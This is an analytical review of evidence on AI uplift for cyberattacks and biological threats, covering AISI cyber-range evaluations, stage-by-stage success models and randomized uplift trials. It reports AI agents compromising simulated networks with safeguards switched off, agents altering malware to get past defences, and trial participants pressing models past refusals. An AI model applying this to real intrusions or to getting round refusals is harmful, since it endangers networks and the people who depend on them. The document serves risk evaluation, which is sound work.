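| Affiliate who buys access | 80% | 40% | 32% | 36.8% | 1.15× |
| State group | 95% | 81% | 77% | 79.4% | 1.03× |

The two affiliates are equally skilled, but the one who can buy access from a broker gets much less uplift. The novice's uplift is by far the largest in relative terms, but it adds only three successes per 100 attempts, compared with 14 for the affiliate with no broker.

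The AI tool also saves some of these attackers money or time, which a test that measured only success would almost entirely miss. If access costs $1,000, the affiliate who used to buy it every time now needs the broker in only 40% of attempts and saves an average of $600 per attempt. If the state group spends 40 days of expert work on an operation, 20 of them on getting in, saving those 20 days in 60% of cases cuts the average to 28 days and lets the same staff run 43% more operations. The state group might still refuse to use the tool if its failures were easy to notice, since spies usually care more than extortionists about staying hidden.

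The market can also increase uplift, because the novice can sell access instead of finishing the attack. With AI, the novice gets into 62% of networks, and an affiliate who buys that access passes the remaining stages 40% of the time. Together they succeed in about 25% of attempts, compared with 3.1% for the novice alone. The extra access leads to more attacks only if affiliates have time to use it. If brokers already offer more access than buyers want, as Darkweb IQ suggests, new sellers may mostly lower the price.

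### Dropping encryption

Other groups besides Cl0p now skip encryption. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, reports in *Out of the Crypt* (2026) that attackers used encryption in 78% of its extortion cases in 2025, down from around 90% or more in 2021–2024. The report also cites Google figures showing that extortion through data theft rose from about 2% of incidents in 2020 to 15% in 2025.

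Unit 42 gives four reasons why some attackers skip encryption and extort victims using only stolen data. Companies can restore their systems from backups more easily, and security software interrupts encryption more often. Copying data out has become very fast, taking 39 seconds from the break-in in one case. Privacy fines and lawsuits have made leaks more expensive for victims. Some ransomware programmes now offer affiliates a theft-only option, according to Sadayappan and colleagues.

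Other figures suggest that encryption is still common. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found that attackers encrypted data in 56% of attacks, up from 50% a year earlier. The Sophos and Unit 42 figures aren't directly comparable, because Unit 42 counts cases it handled in which someone demanded money, while Sophos also includes attacks that victims stopped in time. Sadayappan and colleagues, who left out theft-only cases, found suspected data theft in 77% of ransomware intrusions in 2025, up from 57%. So far, more gangs seem to have added theft than dropped encryption.

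The stage estimates help explain why. In the small-firm baseline, leaving out encryption raises technical success from 6.4% to 8%, but it also weakens the threat, which makes payment harder to get. The baseline has 30% of victims paying when the gang both steals and encrypts data. With theft alone, 24% would have to pay for the gang to get paid as often per attempt. Only 15% of victims of theft-only attacks paid in the second quarter of 2026, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), which draws on the company's work for victims. At that rate, 1.2% of attempts would end in payment, compared with 1.9% for the full attack.

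Stealing data without encrypting it can still be the better choice for an attacker, because it takes less work and the few payments it brings can be very large. The average payment rose to $1.9 million that quarter, which Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Review* (2026) attributes partly to some very high payments for stolen data. Theft alone also removes the need for a ransomware supplier, which may suit people who work alone. In Coveware's *Patch management goes from hard to ludicrous in the agentic AI era* (2026), "lone wolf" attackers made up 13% of first-quarter cases and leaned towards theft only, although groups that encrypt accounted for a disproportionate share of the cases that ended in payment.

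How much AI help matters depends partly on whether attackers can change route. A gang that wants to get paid as often as possible would choose the full attack, which leads to payment 1.9% of the time, over theft alone, at 1.2%. If AI made theft-only attacks 50% more successful, their rate would rise to 1.8%, and the gang would still choose the full attack. Beyond an improvement of about 60%, it would switch to theft alone, and any further improvement in theft-only attacks would directly raise its chance of being paid. After switching, it would gain nothing from AI that only improved encryption.

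Some obstacles are expensive to get around. Bribing or deceiving an employee is often the only way into some well-defended companies, according to a late 2025 Coveware report summarised by SecurityBrief UK. Those routes cost more and expose the attacker to someone who might report the offer.

### When AI helps skilled attackers most

In the invented attack, AI replaces skill, so novices gain the most in relative terms. When AI and skill are complements, meaning that each makes the other more useful, skilled users gain the most. They know what to ask for, notice wrong answers and can carry out the steps that the AI model cannot.

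Experiments support both views. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) report that when 48 people analysed unfamiliar programs, AI roughly doubled the rate at which novices understood the code but did little for experts. In *Beyond Automation*, however, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that people with AI got into a test network's internal systems far more often than people without it, while the same AI working alone never did. That makes AI and people complements, though it doesn't show that the most skilled people gained most.

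Evidence from criminals favours the complements model. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, and found that AI coding tools mostly helped people who already had skills, by replacing copied code, error checking and cheat sheets. Low-skilled users got little from them compared with ready-made scripts. This fits the substitution model too, since a beginner who can download a working script has already replaced the missing skill. Hughes and colleagues also argue that newcomers join forums as much for company and status, which a chatbot can't easily supply, as for instruction. Their study describes early adoption in the ordinary criminal underground and leaves out organised crime groups and states.

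Skilled criminals have since built more ambitious systems. *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (The Hacker News, October 2026) described ransomware affiliates who used AI to carry out intrusions while a person reviewed every step. The operator also supplied infrastructure to other criminals. If operators rent out systems like this, customers could benefit from an expert's supervision without being experts themselves, and the systems would then substitute for skill instead of complementing it.

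Reliability can have the same effect. Suppose spreading through a network takes five correct steps in a row. Without AI, an expert succeeds 70% of the time and a novice 10%. When they use AI, the expert catches and fixes 90% of the AI's mistakes, while the novice catches none. If the AI is right 60% of the time at each step, the expert's success rate rises to 82% and the novice's falls to 8%. If it is right 95% of the time, the expert's rate reaches 98% and the novice's 77%. The weaker model therefore helps only the expert, while the stronger one helps both and removes most of the gap between them. Findings about who benefits can go out of date quickly as models improve.

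The change is likely to come sooner at stages where mistakes are obvious. A novice can see at once that a login has failed and ask the AI to try something else. It is much harder to see that a successful login has set off an alarm, and avoiding the alarm may still take an expert.

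## AI agents tested on whole attack simulations

By late 2026, the strongest AI models could take over a simulated company network without human help. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra 11, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Their true success rates could still be somewhat below 100%, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of solving the range in all 12 runs.

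AISI deliberately left a weak route into its earlier ranges but not into Zero Energy. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes how the models ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools until they had administrator control of the research part of the network.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup mistake let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They had no login details but were effectively in the position of an intruder with a foothold. Like AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy therefore mostly tested the stages after initial access. AISI also turned off a Windows feature that protects login credentials, because it worked badly in the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but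 also less to search.

### Skill scores and completed attacks

The Astra models never failed, so their results can't show which stages are hardest for them. Tests from earlier in 2026 are more useful for identifying hard stages because the models in them succeeded only some of the time.

In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model had solved any of them a year earlier. AISI also ran the model ten times on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a weakly defended company. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of the ten runs, and it averaged 22 steps per run. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

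Nobody could have predicted the three completed runs from the model's 73% success rate on expert tasks. If each of the 32 steps were as hard as an expert task and the steps were independent, the model would finish about one run in 24,000, so most steps must be much easier than that. The model would have a 28% chance of completing four expert tasks in a row, which is close to the observed three in ten, but there was no way to know in advance that the range was about as hard as four such tasks.

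Skill scores are also an imperfect guide to which of two models will get further in an attack simulation. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of expert tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, but GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones less often, in only two of ten runs. That reversal could easily be chance, since even three successes in ten are compatible with true rates from about 7% to 65%.

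The gap was larger between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. They performed equally well on 70 skill tasks, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, but GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps on the range, five fewer than Opus 4.6.

A model can also fail a test of one attack skill and still complete a whole simulation. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, another downloadable Chinese model, on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the leading models did so for about 20 of the flaws (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It still completed The Last Ones in one of ten runs, because the route through that network didn't depend on this skill.

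Some skill tests have also become too easy to separate the best models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that Mythos Preview always solved the six longest tasks in the skill tests, which would take experts eight to 12 hours each. A newer version of the model completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs, up from three earlier, although a change that size could be luck. It still failed the other four runs, while the longest skill tasks no longer produced any failures.

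Testing the whole chain doesn't show how a model would do at later stages if it gets stuck at an early one. In April, Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. Only a separate test could have shown how well it could attack the industrial part. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten runs.

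### The constant-hazard model

A simple way to connect the length of a task with the chance of completing it is to assume a constant hazard, meaning that the chance of failure is the same in every minute of work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that this assumption fitted results from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Length here means the time a human would need. If h is the length at which an agent succeeds half the time, its chance of completing a task of length t is

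P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Ord calls h the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes a one-day task 50% of the time completes a two-day task 25% of the time. This is the multiplicative model with a large number of small, equally hard steps. Ord suggested that the model might fit well because agents were bad at recovering from mistakes, so failing any part of a task meant failing all of it.

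The Last Ones offers a test, because AISI recorded how far each run got. With 32 equal and independent steps, finishing 30% of the time requires a 96.3% chance of success at each step, since 0.963³² is about 0.3. If p is the chance at each step, the average number of completed steps should be

p + p² + … + p³² = p(1 − p³²) / (1 − p)

or about 18 for Mythos Preview. The actual average was 22. The same calculation for the other results gives:

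| Model on The Last Ones | Completed runs | Implied success per step | Predicted average steps | Actual average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 93.1% | 12.1 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 96.3% | 18.3 | 22 |
| Leading US models, July | 6 and 7 of 10 | 98.7% | 25.8 | 28.5 |

Every AI model got further than a constant hazard would predict. In April, the seven unsuccessful Mythos Preview runs averaged about 17.7 steps before stopping, while a constant hazard would predict 12.4. Failures seem to have been concentrated at later or harder steps, but with only seven runs, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. The agreement between the three rows is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the models attacked the same network and may have met the same obstacle.

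A single hard step would explain the April figures quite well. Suppose the first 18 steps always work, the next works 30% of the time, and the rest always work. The average would then be 0.3 × 32 + 0.7 × 18 = 22.2 steps. With such a strict bottleneck, a model that improved only at the other steps would complete no more attacks. If all 32 steps were equally hard, halving the chance of failure at each one would raise completion from 30% to 55%. The average number of steps fits a single bottleneck better than equally hard steps, but many mixtures of easy and hard steps would fit too.

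A half-life estimated from one kind of test also doesn't predict results on another. Completing a 20-hour attack 60% of the time implies a half-life of about 27 hours, and therefore an 82% chance of completing an eight-hour task. Mythos Preview solved its six longest skill tasks every time, even with a much smaller computing budget. If AISI made five attempts at each, as in its other skill tests, a model with an 82% success rate would succeed on all 30 attempts only about 0.2% of the time. An hour of human work on a range therefore seems harder for the model than an hour on a self-contained skill task.

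Outside hacking, the evidence for a constant hazard is mixed. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), an analysis of more than 10,000 agent runs, compared several curves for how success declines as tasks get longer. The curve with a constant chance of failure fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to some length and then failed abruptly. An evaluator who had tested only shorter tasks would not have predicted that drop.

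METR's own results depart from the model in a different direction. With a constant hazard, the length of task that an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third of the length it completes half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that it was a quarter to a sixth. Ord later concluded that the hazard probably falls as a task goes on, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton using the Weibull curve,

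P(success) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

where s sets the timescale. The hazard is constant when k is 1 and falls when k is below 1. Hamilton's values for leading models were between 0.6 and 0.9. At 0.7, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a task has a 32% chance with one twice as long, instead of 25%.

The falling hazard in METR's data does not necessarily conflict with the late failures on The Last Ones, because the two datasets measure different things. METR's curve combines many tasks, some much harder than others of the same length. The long tasks that agents still complete are mostly the easy ones, so the hazard appears to fall even if it is constant within each task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows mathematically that curves like METR's cannot rule out a hazard that rises during a task. Records of how far repeated runs got on the same task, like AISI's, are better suited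 to testing whether it rises, but ten runs are too few to settle the question.

Zhao also found that a step can become harder because it belongs to a longer task. In four experiments with two downloadable models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were identical in both versions. Much of the effect came from the longer lists the models had to handle. The tasks were artificial and didn't involve hacking, but if the same holds for attacks, multiplying scores from separate stages will overstate an agent's chances of success even when nobody is defending the network.

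### Larger computing budgets

A failed step on a range rarely ends the run, because no defender removes the agent. The agent can keep trying until it uses up its budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones. An agent that would eventually have passed every step can therefore still fall short because it runs out of tokens.

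In a simplified model, every step eventually succeeds but takes a random number of tokens, 3.5 million on average. If the token counts vary as much as the waiting times between random events, 28% of runs finish within 100 million tokens, and the average run completes about 28 steps. The constant-hazard model, in which every failure is final, predicts 18 steps. The actual average, 22, is between the two. Doubling the token budget would let nearly every run finish in the simplified model but would make no difference if failures were final.

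AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress at the 100-million-token limit and expected it to do better with more. Older models gained much less from extra tokens. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes a chart on which GPT-4o's progress levels off early, while the newest models climb steeply after the first million tokens. Some stages were bottlenecks that GPT-4o could not get past even with more tokens, but the newer models often could by working longer.

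The token budget also affects scores on individual skills. In the May tests, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest skill tasks with 2.5 million tokens each, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. The limit lets AISI compare models over time, but it understates what a patient attacker could do. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy may also understate its ability, since AISI says that more time, more tokens or different instructions might have helped it succeed.

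These budgets are cheap by criminal standards. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, less than the pay for a day and a half of work at the Russian wage that Murray and colleagues assumed. The median cost for GPT-6 Astra was $429. Both models solved the range in every completed run, but the time fell from 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra.

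### Software that gets a model past a bottleneck

An early test of multistage attacks shows that how a model works with its tools can be a bottleneck. For *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, some modelled on real breaches. They counted an attack as successful if it reached at least one important machine or set of data. The best existing system, which used Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded in only three of the 40.

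To find out why, Singer and colleagues compared the systems' actions on ten networks against solutions prepared by hand. Depending on the model, the best system correctly carried out only 1–30% of the necessary tasks. The systems pursued irrelevant tasks, made mistakes in relevant ones and had trouble reliably using machines they had already taken over. They also accumulated so much text that it interfered with their later work. If a system has a 30% chance of completing each task and cannot retry, it would complete a chain of five independent tasks about once in 400 attempts.

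Singer and colleagues then built Incalmo, a system in which the language model chooses what to do next and specialised software handles the details. It succeeded in 37 of the 40 networks. Each successful attack took 12 to 54 minutes, and model costs were at most $15. Smaller models using Incalmo also succeeded in most networks. The models could already plan well enough, and the software supplied the skill they lacked. Testing Claude Sonnet 4 alone would have given the same result before and after Incalmo existed, even though Incalmo made the model far more likely to complete an attack.

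The consulting firm Booz Allen saw a similar effect in September 2026. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the firm gave 18 models an attacker's computer but no supporting software, and only Claude Mythos completed the intrusion. When the firm then added such software to the model ranked 15th, that model matched the leader. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that evaluators should judge the model and its tools together. That makes sense for attackers who can build or obtain good tools, but ranking models without tools may still be informative about attackers who can't.

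### Defenders and the missing stages

Most of these results come from networks where no one responds to an attack. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, and The Last Ones had no penalty for setting off alarms. The scores therefore don't account for the risk of detection with each failed attempt.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) added AI agents as defenders. Attacking agents succeeded 41–100% of the time without defenders and 0–55% with them. In a simulation of a military network, the defending agent kept the attacker from taking any of the 15 machines. In a simulation of a company, it tripled the time the attacker needed and reduced the number of machines taken by 45%. Results depended heavily on how well the defenders could monitor the network. The best attacking model, Opus 4.6, is much weaker than the Astra models, so these figures may overstate how well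 the same defences would work now, though defenders can use stronger models too.

Another range study, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), found that agents could alter malicious programs to get past a machine's defences but still left warning signs. They also struggled with long sequences of work after breaking in, and their results varied widely between runs. Zero Energy suggests that the best models have since largely overcome the problem with long sequences, but it gives no comparable evidence about stealth because nobody was there to act on a warning.

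Ranges also leave out the choice of target. Criminals can choose poorly defended victims, so a low success rate on a hardened range may understate how well a model would do against them. A spy who has to get into a particular company can't switch to an easier one, so success on an easy range is less informative about that kind of attack.

The simulated attacks usually end when the agent controls the network or reaches certain data, before anyone tries to collect a ransom. Ranges directly test privilege escalation, discovery and lateral movement. Suppose AI raised the success rate of each of these three stages to 100% in the baseline for small firms. Technical success would rise from 6.4% to 16.5% of attempts, a 2.6-fold uplift. With 30% of victims still paying, the gang would get paid in about 5% of attempts, up from 1.9%. Most of the remaining failures would happen at initial access, execution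 and payment.

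## Controlled trials of people working with AI

Researchers running an uplift trial usually assign participants at random to work with or without AI, so that skill and motivation differ between the groups only by chance. The control group can normally use search engines and ordinary websites, since attackers would have those anyway. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as the main term for what such trials measure, because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always show.

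The most direct test of a combining rule is a trial that records how far each person gets and whether they finish. Suppose 100 people attempt an attack without AI, 60 pass the first stage, and 12 of those finish. In another group of 100, AI gets 90 people through the first stage but helps with nothing else. If the extra 30 are as capable as the other 60, a fifth of them will also finish, for a total of 18, as the multiplicative model predicts. But people who needed AI to pass the first stage are probably weaker than those who didn't. If none of them can complete the rest of the attack, only 12 people will finish, the same number as without AI.

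In that case, 13% of those who pass the first stage finish, down from 20%, even though AI made nobody worse. Random assignment makes the two full groups comparable, but not the people in each group who reach a later stage.

Some designs test the same people twice. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, has a control group, a group with AI, and a crossover group that works without AI on the first day and with it on the second. Graders score each element of the participants' written plans. Comparing people with themselves controls for differences in skill between people, but by the second day they have had a day's practice. A control group that works on both days shows how much of the improvement comes from practice.

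### Trials of simulated attacks

An early cyber trial had no such control group. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3 405B with 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half technical staff from other fields. Each participant spent an hour on a hacking challenge without AI, then an hour with AI on a different challenge of similar difficulty. The challenges had four phases: reconnaissance, finding a flaw, exploiting it and gaining higher privileges. With AI, novices completed 22% more phases and spent about nine minutes less on each, while experts completed 6% fewer. Neither difference in phases completed was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge, with or without AI.

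Practice could explain the novices' gain, because everyone worked without AI first. Other problems, such as second sessions that ran into people's meetings, could have hidden a gain. The lack of finishers is also weak evidence, because even if the true completion rate with AI were 9%, there would be about a 5% chance that none of 31 novices would finish. The study therefore can't show whether the extra phases would have led to more completed attacks. The model is also now so old that the results are mainly of historical interest.

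*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest cyber trial so far, which RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND gave 157 people three attack chains to complete from start to finish. Half of the participants could use 2025 AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and five points higher among more technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The differences in completion were generally not statistically significant.

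Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, more than it improved their work throughout. On the easiest chain, the early gain may have lasted to the end. On the harder chains, a later bottleneck may have cancelled it, but so few people finished that a trial of this size would probably not have detected even a doubling of the completion rate.

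Among participants who finished, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, although these differences weren't significant either. Because the figures exclude people who didn't finish, they understate the time saved if AI helped some slower people finish who would otherwise have failed. Safeguards also affected the results. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times.

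In *Script Kiddie Uplift* (Che, Poveda and colleagues), 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight small hacking tasks, some with code written by mid-2025 AI models and some with only the internet. Attempts with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). When the researchers compared the groups task by task and combined the eight results, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The tasks covered five ATT&CK tactics but did not form a single attack, so the study measured progress within stages and not whether that progress carries through from one stage to the next.

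The test-network experiment by Yu and colleagues is the clearest case of a gain at a later stage. The researchers paired 40 people by experience and randomly chose one person in each pair to have access to the coding tool Claude Code with the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash model. Everyone had eight hours. All 40 got into the outer part of the network, so a test of that stage alone would have shown no uplift. But 13 of the 20 people with AI reached the internal systems, compared with three of the 20 without it, a 4.3-fold uplift. If the pairing is ignored, chance alone would produce a gap that large about three times in 1,000.

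After reaching the internal systems, the two groups did about equally well. The 13 people with AI found security problems on 7.8 machines on average, and the three without it on 8.0. AI seems to have helped mostly with the move from the outer network to the inner one, though three people are too few for a reliable comparison. The task was also open-ended, so the experiment doesn't show whether more people would have completed theft or extortion.

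The session records suggest that people helped by redirecting the AI. When it stalled on one website, a participant sent it to another, and from there it reached an internal system. The same AI working alone stayed on the first website and found 22 valid security problems, more than the average person with AI, but reached no internal systems. Its bottleneck was apparently choosing where to work. But the researchers ran the AI alone only once, so it may have failed by chance even if it would succeed in half of all runs.

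Of the 13 people who got in with AI, 12 used the same entry point. Two of the three who got in without AI used a different route, which worked for nobody with AI. Attackers using the same AI model may therefore succeed or fail together, and a defender who closes one gap could stop many of them. Participants with AI also made 505 attempts on systems the rules put off limits, compared with eight by those without AI. Criminals don't care about such rules, but that much stray activity could expose them in a monitored network.

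### Trials in biology

Researchers have run similar trials in biology, where a project also fails if one necessary stage fails. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 experts and 50 students, half of whom had access to GPT-4. They answered written questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on a ten-point accuracy scale than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

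OpenAI based each question on a different biological agent and process so that nobody could combine the answers into a usable plan. This sensible precaution meant that the study couldn't measure performance on a whole task. The scores can't be multiplied to estimate this either, because a gain of 0.88 points is not a change in the chance of passing a stage. The researchers also found that dangerous information was easier to find online than they had expected, and suggested that laboratory access and expertise were more likely to be the bottleneck. If so, improving the written answers might make little difference to the whole project.

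*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of practical laboratory work that followed in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks using harmless materials. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results.

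Five of the 76 people without AI (6.6%) and four of the 77 with it (5.2%) completed the core sequence. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, at 68.8% compared with 55.3%. Even that difference narrowly missed statistical significance, although it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. These results overlap as evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones.

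These results allow a rough test of the multiplicative model. Without AI, 42 people succeeded at growing cells, and five of them (12%) completed the other two core tasks. With AI, 53 people succeeded at growing cells, and four of them completed the other two. At the 12% rate, about six would have finished, but chance would produce four or fewer almost a quarter of the time. The trial is therefore compatible both with a gain that carries through in full to the later tasks and with one that stops at the next bottleneck.

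Even this trial tested only part of a project. The researchers supplied the materials and equipment. Participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try producing a virus, but they never had to carry out all the steps as one continuous project.

Computer-based tests found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the laboratory trial, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The laboratory participants could use that knowledge only if they asked the right questions, recognised wrong answers and had the manual skill to follow good advice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

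### How many people a trial needs

Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to finish. In their pilot simulations, the chances of success at the three core tasks were 53%, 58.5% and 42% without AI, and 58%, 85.5% and 63% with it. Multiplying these as if they were independent gives 13% and 31%. The researchers assumed that people who succeeded at growing cells would also be more likely to succeed at producing a virus, which raised the estimates to 18.8% and 40.4%. They chose a sample large enough to detect that difference. The completion rate without AI was about a third of the planned one, mostly because assembling DNA and producing a virus proved much harder than expected. This is stronger evidence against the estimates for each task than against the method used to combine them.

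A standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the completion rates without and with AI. The value of z₁ depends on how often the researchers are willing to see an effect that isn't there, and is 1.645 for a 5% risk in a test that looks only for improvement. The value of z₂ depends on the trial's power, its chance of detecting a real effect, and is 1.282 for a power of 90%. For a doubling from 5% to 10%,

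n = 8.57 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 470

The trial would need about 940 people, six times as many as the laboratory trial had. At 156 hours each, they would spend almost 150,000 hours in total. The table shows how quickly the number of people needed falls when the task is easier.

| Completion without AI | Completion with AI | People per group for 80% power | People per group for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
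| 1% | 2% | 1,820 | 2,530 |
| 5% | 10% | 340 | 470 |
| 10% | 20% | 155 | 214 |
| 25% | 50% | 43 | 60 |

A doubling is also a large effect. If the full gain in growing cells had carried through to completion and AI had helped with nothing else, the completion rate would have risen from 6.6% to 8.2%. Detecting that rise with 90% power would take about 4,500 people per group. A trial large enough to detect uplift at one stage can therefore be far too small to detect the resulting uplift in completion.

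The researchers calculated that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have meant a completion rate of about 12% with AI. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut completion to a quarter or more than doubled it. However, an increase of more than about seven percentage points is unlikely, which excludes the 21.6 points that the researchers had planned for. The trial therefore shows that AI models of mid-2025 did not make the work easy for novices, but they may still have affected completion.

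To get more information from the same number of people, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI multiplied completion of the core sequence by 1.32, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35. This estimate is steadier than one based on nine finishers. But the model assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so success at the easier tasks raises the estimate for the whole sequence. The model is therefore a weak test of whether gains at individual stages carry through, since it partly assumes that they do.

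Researchers could also accept weaker evidence before raising an alarm. OpenAI argues that the usual significance tests are designed to avoid false alarms, while missing a real danger may be the more serious mistake. The rise in total accuracy in its own study would have been significant without the correction for multiple comparisons. A more tolerant threshold would help with moderately rare outcomes, but no threshold would reveal much in a trial where nobody finishes.

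### Novices and experts

The trials differ on who gains most. The RAND and Meta results favour novices, but neither study found a significant difference. Che and colleagues found that participants below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the best performers. Some of that improvement would have happened anyway if participants were ranked on the same unaided attempts used for comparison, because people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time.

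In the OpenAI study, experts gained more than students. But the experts used a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while students spent time trying to get around refusals, so the difference may have little to do with skill. In a hacking contest run by the training company Hack The Box, experienced teams gained a good deal from AI agents and less-skilled ones did worse, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). However, the 120 teams that used AI and the 958 that didn't were not randomly assigned, so they may have differed in many other ways.

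Differences in task difficulty may explain some of the disagreement. If AI doubled everyone's odds of finishing an easy task, a novice might go from 30% to 46% and an expert from 90% to 95%, so the novice would gain 16 percentage points and the expert five. On a hard task, the same doubling might take the novice from 1% to 2% and the expert from 10% to 18%, so the novice would gain one point and the expert eight. The gains on RAND's easiest chain, 18 points for novices and five for experts, resemble the easy case, so they are poor evidence that AI helps novices more in general.

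The 13-point gap between those two gains is also uncertain. Its standard error would have been about 16 points if all 157 people had attempted the chain, in four equal groups, and about half had finished. Testing whether AI helps one group more than another takes far more people than testing whether it helps at all.

### Results from older models

Within a month of publishing their trial, RAND researchers reported that an AI agent had outperformed most of its participants. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The AI solved each one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. Most participants in the original trial had failed the harder challenges, even with eight hours and a chatbot. The researchers gave the AI no meaningful hacking knowledge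 in their instructions and intervened only slightly, to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

This retest had no human participants, and in one case a model used progress that an earlier model had left on the target. But its results make the 2025 completion rates a poor guide to what a novice can do now. If 5% of people finished without AI and 90% with it, a trial with ten people in each group would almost certainly detect the difference. Too few people finished in trials of chatbots that helped with parts of an attack, but that problem largely disappears when an agent can carry out the whole exercise.

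The targets were passive, though, and Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can detect and counter an attack. The laboratory results may go out of date more slowly than the cyber results, because a coding agent can type commands for a novice but can't handle samples without suitable equipment. But the laboratory results are still old, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating them as a worst-case estimate. Newer models make fewer mistakes designing experiments, and people have had more practice using AI.

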